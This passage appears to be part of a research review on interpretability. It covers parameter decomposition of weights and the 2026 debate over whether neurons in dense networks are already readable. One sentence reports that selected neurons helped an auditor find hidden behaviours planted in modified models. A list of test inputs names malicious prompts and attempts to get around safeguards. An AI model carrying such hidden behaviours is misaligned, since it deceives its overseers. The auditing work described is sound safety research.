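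Even without extra training, AB only approximates W. In the version with a quarter as many entries, the difference between the two matrices was 41.5% of the overall size of W, although the loss hardly rose. AB therefore kept most of what W does on typical text, but it could behave differently on unusual inputs. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the units can depend on the sample of text and other settings, so another run could produce a different circuit for the same task.

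### Splitting weights into parts used on different inputs

Parameter decomposition stays closer to the original weights. It splits them into pieces that add up to the originals, with the aim that only a few pieces matter on any one input. Each piece can have many connections, so the sparsity is in how often each piece matters.

The earliest version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), was too slow and too sensitive to its settings for practical use, according to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025). That paper's method, SPD, uses simpler pieces, each of which lies within a single matrix, reads from one direction and writes to one direction. It learns which pieces an input needs by weakening the others at random and checking whether the output changes. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapts SPD to transformers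 and recovers the expected two steps of an induction head in a toy model.

Braun and colleagues, whose pronoun circuit grew from six pieces to 150 under stricter testing, used an adversarial successor to SPD. They applied it to all 24 attention and feed-forward matrices of their four-layer language model. The model needed about 205 of roughly 10,000 active pieces at each token, and the pieces tended to matter on recognizable kinds of text.

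A remainder term covers any difference between the pieces and the original weights, so the full sum is exact. The claim that a few pieces are enough for each input is only approximately true:

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of original training needed to reach this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
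| Only the needed pieces | 2.94 | 12% |

The model also tolerated a short search for the most damaging way to weaken the unneeded pieces, but a search eight times as long made its predictions completely different from the original's. Braun and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches would be undesirable, so it is unclear how much this failure counts against the explanation.

The method would also have trouble separating circuits that are all active on every token, according to a comment on Braun and colleagues' forum post. If a model has two mechanisms for the same job, the decomposition may find one and leave the other in the remainder, as happened in a toy model that Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) studied in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. They mainly aim to reduce the computation needed by decomposing only the parts of a model that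 process chosen inputs. They used this to extract a submodel for CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages.

The adversarial method has had trouble with larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied it to one matrix in each of three models and compared it with their own method, which learns features of the activations and pieces of the weights together. They gave a language model four passages that activated one piece and a fifth that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20.

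| Model | Cao and colleagues | Braun and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.22 |

Researchers with a rival method reported the adversarial method's poor scores. But Yan and colleagues also found that the adversarial method, in its original form, reproduced single matrices too poorly for a fair comparison of circuits.

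Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 Small and looked for the parts of a well-studied circuit that names the right person in a sentence. Removing one pair of pieces from the weights largely suppressed the attention pattern of a head in this circuit. This is good causal evidence because they changed the original model rather than a copy.

Their method produces clearer pieces partly by dropping a safeguard. The pieces must reproduce each matrix's outputs on ordinary text, but they don't have to add up to the original weights or withstand removal in every combination. When the researchers added these requirements, the results were mixed or worse.

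## Are ordinary full-precision networks already readable?

Researchers who study sparse models, or sparse rewritings of dense ones, usually assume that the neurons of an ordinary dense network are too mixed to read. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argues that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding because many of them respond to unrelated concepts.

In 2026, researchers at several organisations challenged this view, using different models and methods. Their results are the baseline that discrete and sparse networks have to improve on. If most neurons in a dense network already have short, accurate descriptions, restricting the weights can't improve those descriptions much.

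### Small circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues counted the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, needs to make verbs agree with their subjects. After "The athlete that the managers like", for instance, the model should score "does" above "do". The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributes to the difference between the two scores, kept the neurons with the highest estimates, and fixed the rest at their average activations.

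About 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to control its choice, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores for faithfulness and completeness. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

Neurons had done much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because these used the outputs of feed-forward layers instead of the neurons' own activations. Each coordinate of a layer's output is a weighted sum of all 14,336 neurons in that layer, so it mixes them even if each neuron is easy to interpret on its own. Switching to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap. This method replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones that match them on the given input.

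A circuit can be small even if its neurons are not readable. For example, a neuron that responds to plural subjects, chemical formulas and French could still work perfectly in the agreement circuit, because the test sentences contain no chemistry or French.

Another experiment gives some evidence about what neurons mean. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the method found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. These interventions changed the original model's behaviour, but the six groups leave out 234 of the 257 neurons,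 and changing the "state" group did not alter the model's top answer.

### Were the famous mixed neurons misread?

Some of the best-known evidence for superposition came from InceptionV1, an image network. In one circuit, a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several neurons for dogs. Nick Cammarata, who found the circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, thought the network was storing "car" in an unused combination of neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now calls this interpretation an error because no later neuron reads that combination. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

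InceptionV1's last layer had seemed even worse, with almost no neurons that were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. The size and training data stayed the same, but 99% to 100% of its last-layer neurons were now easy to interpret. In this account, the layer had been hard to interpret because of the original architecture and weak tools for studying it, and the numerical format of the weights played no part.

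Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several specific ones. If a shortage of neurons caused unrelated concepts to share them, the smallest networks should have had the most sharing of this kind, but they did not.

This result is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, in which copying a wide layer into a narrow one produced neurons with unrelated functions. But the narrow layer had to reproduce all the fine distinctions in the wide layer's outputs, whereas a small network trained from scratch can do without some of them. One experiment used images and the other used children's stories, so neither result settles what happens in large language models.

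For language models, Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. A neuron in this model can have a positive or a negative activation, and the audits treat each sign, or pole, separately:

| Function of the pole | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2% to 4% |

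The older figures were far lower. In Anthropic's 2023 study, the median neuron of a one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and standard of success have all changed since then, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% does not measure how much clearer neurons have become.

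Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then grew during training to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization and believes it explains most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity. The neuron would look polysemantic to someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself", but the way it grew during training gives a reason for the combination.

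Both would need to know all three patterns to predict when the neuron is active. The example therefore shows that a neuron's functions can be related, but not that its description is short. Superposition is a stronger claim than polysemanticity because it includes the idea that the combinations are arbitrary. Cammarata's examples are better evidence against that idea than against polysemanticity.

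Weak activations add to the uncertainty. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also activates weakly on stories about other voyages and on steam engines. Some of its activations seemed unrelated until Cammarata noticed that the next word was "boat". The analysis tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how much such activations count, and presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis.

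### Removing the weak activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published in November as a more technical companion to the essay, examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts. The selected experts contain 4,096 neurons in total. Keeping the 320 most strongly active neurons and setting the other 92.2% to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. If the original loss were 2 nats, the increase would be 0.058 nats, which means about 6% less probability for the correct token on average.

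They then looked for the functions of individual neurons. Each time a neuron mattered, they traced which earlier parts of the model had activated it and which later parts used its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". A neuron that responds to Colorado, for instance, has a rare mode for tornadoes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. This approach can reveal a common function behind texts that look unrelated, which a person reading only the texts might miss.

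AI agents also experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A language model used the description to judge whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- A simulation based on the description replaced the neuron's strong activations. It undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the damage that was possible to undo.
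- The descriptions made it possible to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is easier than 95% suggests because it uses random text. For the same reason, Quirke and colleagues' flawed description of a "search" feature got a perfect score. The simulation is more demanding because it checks whether the description preserves what the neuron does in the model, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues argue that these activations matter most, and they acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

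A much smaller project on Gemma-2-2B, *do we need sparsity afterall*, found a similar pattern in about 20 hours of work. The model's activations were spread over many neurons, but the few neurons with large causal effects often had recognizable roles, such as tracking a person or thing.

### A smaller share but a larger number

A fixed percentage of a model's neurons can be a very large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply posted on LessWrong, applied Goodfire's measure to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it measured how many of the most active neurons had to be kept for each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%.

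In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed still rose about twentyfold:

| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
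| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even if each of the 286,000 neurons had a perfect ten-word description, the descriptions for a single token would total nearly three million words, too many for anyone to read as an explanation.

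Part of the increase in Gemma 3 comes from depth. The smallest model has 18 layers and the largest has 62, so the number of neurons needed per layer rose only about sixfold, from roughly 780 to 4,600. The test also became stricter as the models improved, because the limit was a percentage of the loss. A rise of 2.9% is 0.087 nats for a model with a loss of 3, but only 0.058 nats for one with a loss of 2. A fixed limit in nats might therefore have given a smaller increase.

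The reply also questions the 7.8% figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model Goodfire used. Every token in this model also passes through a shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Counting the shared expert's neurons raises the share kept to about 18%. Ranking them together with all the other neurons lowers it to 12%, which is still a small share.

A router can also make neurons look selective by sending only certain tokens to their expert. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The study does not yet include this test for Goodfire's model, where the router's choice depends much less on which token it receives.

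These measurements are consistent with individual neurons having describable functions, because the study counted neurons without examining what each one does. The counts also cover almost everything a model does on a token. Explaining one behaviour can take far fewer neurons, such as the about 200 in the agreement circuit. The reply is therefore a stronger objection to the idea that readable neurons would make a large model's complete computation readable than to the idea that individual neurons are readable.

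### What a neuron adds

A neuron can respond to unrelated texts, but it always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream. The multiplier is the neuron's activation, so the input can change only the size and sign of what the neuron adds.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, therefore studied what neurons add as well as what activates them. For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active when the model is naming the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is naming the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", but an existing automatic description of when it activates does not mention the name.

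The researchers interpreted the neurons' output vectors with a tool they call the J-lens, and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In at most about 1% of sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. An output vector also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which would let researchers compare neurons in different parts of a model.

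The 1% figure does not mean that 99% of neurons are monosemantic in the older sense. The "John" neuron has a simple output, but predicting when it will be active requires knowing about both the software and the Gospel. It represents two features if we define features by what the neuron detects and one if we define them by what it adds, and a full explanation has to cover both its detection and its output.

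How a model recalls facts is harder to understand. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. So a person might recognize what each neuron contributes and still have to combine many contributions to explain one answer.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that readable neurons are also useful in practice. Neurons chosen by what activates them and what they add generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered models' behaviour about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had modified. These tests don't rely on scoring how good a description sounds, but they can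 succeed even if only some neurons are clear.

### Clear on which texts?

The choice of text can also affect how readable a neuron seems. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that interpretability matters most for behaviour that nobody expected, so descriptions that work on familiar text are not enough. The post asks for tests on five kinds of input:

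- new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt
- random gibberish
- rare tokens that make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that training has given special emphasis
- malicious prompts and attempts to get around safeguards

The post also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. A description such as "active on text about Colorado" might fail this test even if it is accurate, since anyone can see that the prompt mentions Colorado.

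The objection is not backed by experiments, so it does not show that the new descriptions fail on unusual text. But Shone and Dunlap cite a precedent, 2021 work by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. Tigges and colleagues generated text that activates neurons more strongly than ordinary text does, which is some evidence that their descriptions extend beyond the original sample. This tests whether a neuron responds to more of what its description predicts, but not whether it also responds to something the description leaves out.

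### Readable neurons and unreadable connections

If the challenge is broadly right, a network can have readable neurons without discrete or sparse weights. Clear neurons in a ternary network would then be evidence that ternary weights help only if they were clearer than the neurons in a comparable dense network. The same applies to weight-sparse models, although their main advantage was never in the neurons alone.

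Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found short, reliable descriptions for only 1.5% and 0.4% of the individual weights in their two dense models. Readable neurons would not be enough to make the weights readable, because interference in the residual stream can still connect units that never work together. Turner and colleagues report that their group at Anthropic had earlier found many virtual weights of this kind in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, between features that were never active together in millions of tokens.

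In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects a well-trained model that uses most of its capacity to have something like superposition in the residual stream but not in its neurons. Linsefors argues that the residual stream needs compression much more, and that superposition everywhere would create so much interference that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. Linsefors also notes that Braun and colleagues, using adversarial decomposition, found fewer active pieces in the feed-forward layers than there were neurons. This evidence does not demonstrate that the expectation is correct, but it would fit both sets of findings, since the same model could have clear neurons and tangled weights.

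When Arora and colleagues also traced the connections between neurons in the agreement task, they needed about 100,000 edges to reach just over 80% faithfulness. The string-closing circuit of Gao and colleagues had nine edges. The comparison is loose, because the tasks and models differ greatly and the edges in Llama are estimated influences between neurons, not single stored weights. Still, it concerns the number of connections, which sparse weights reduce but clearer neurons do not. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they recommend grouping neurons and improving the automatic descriptions.
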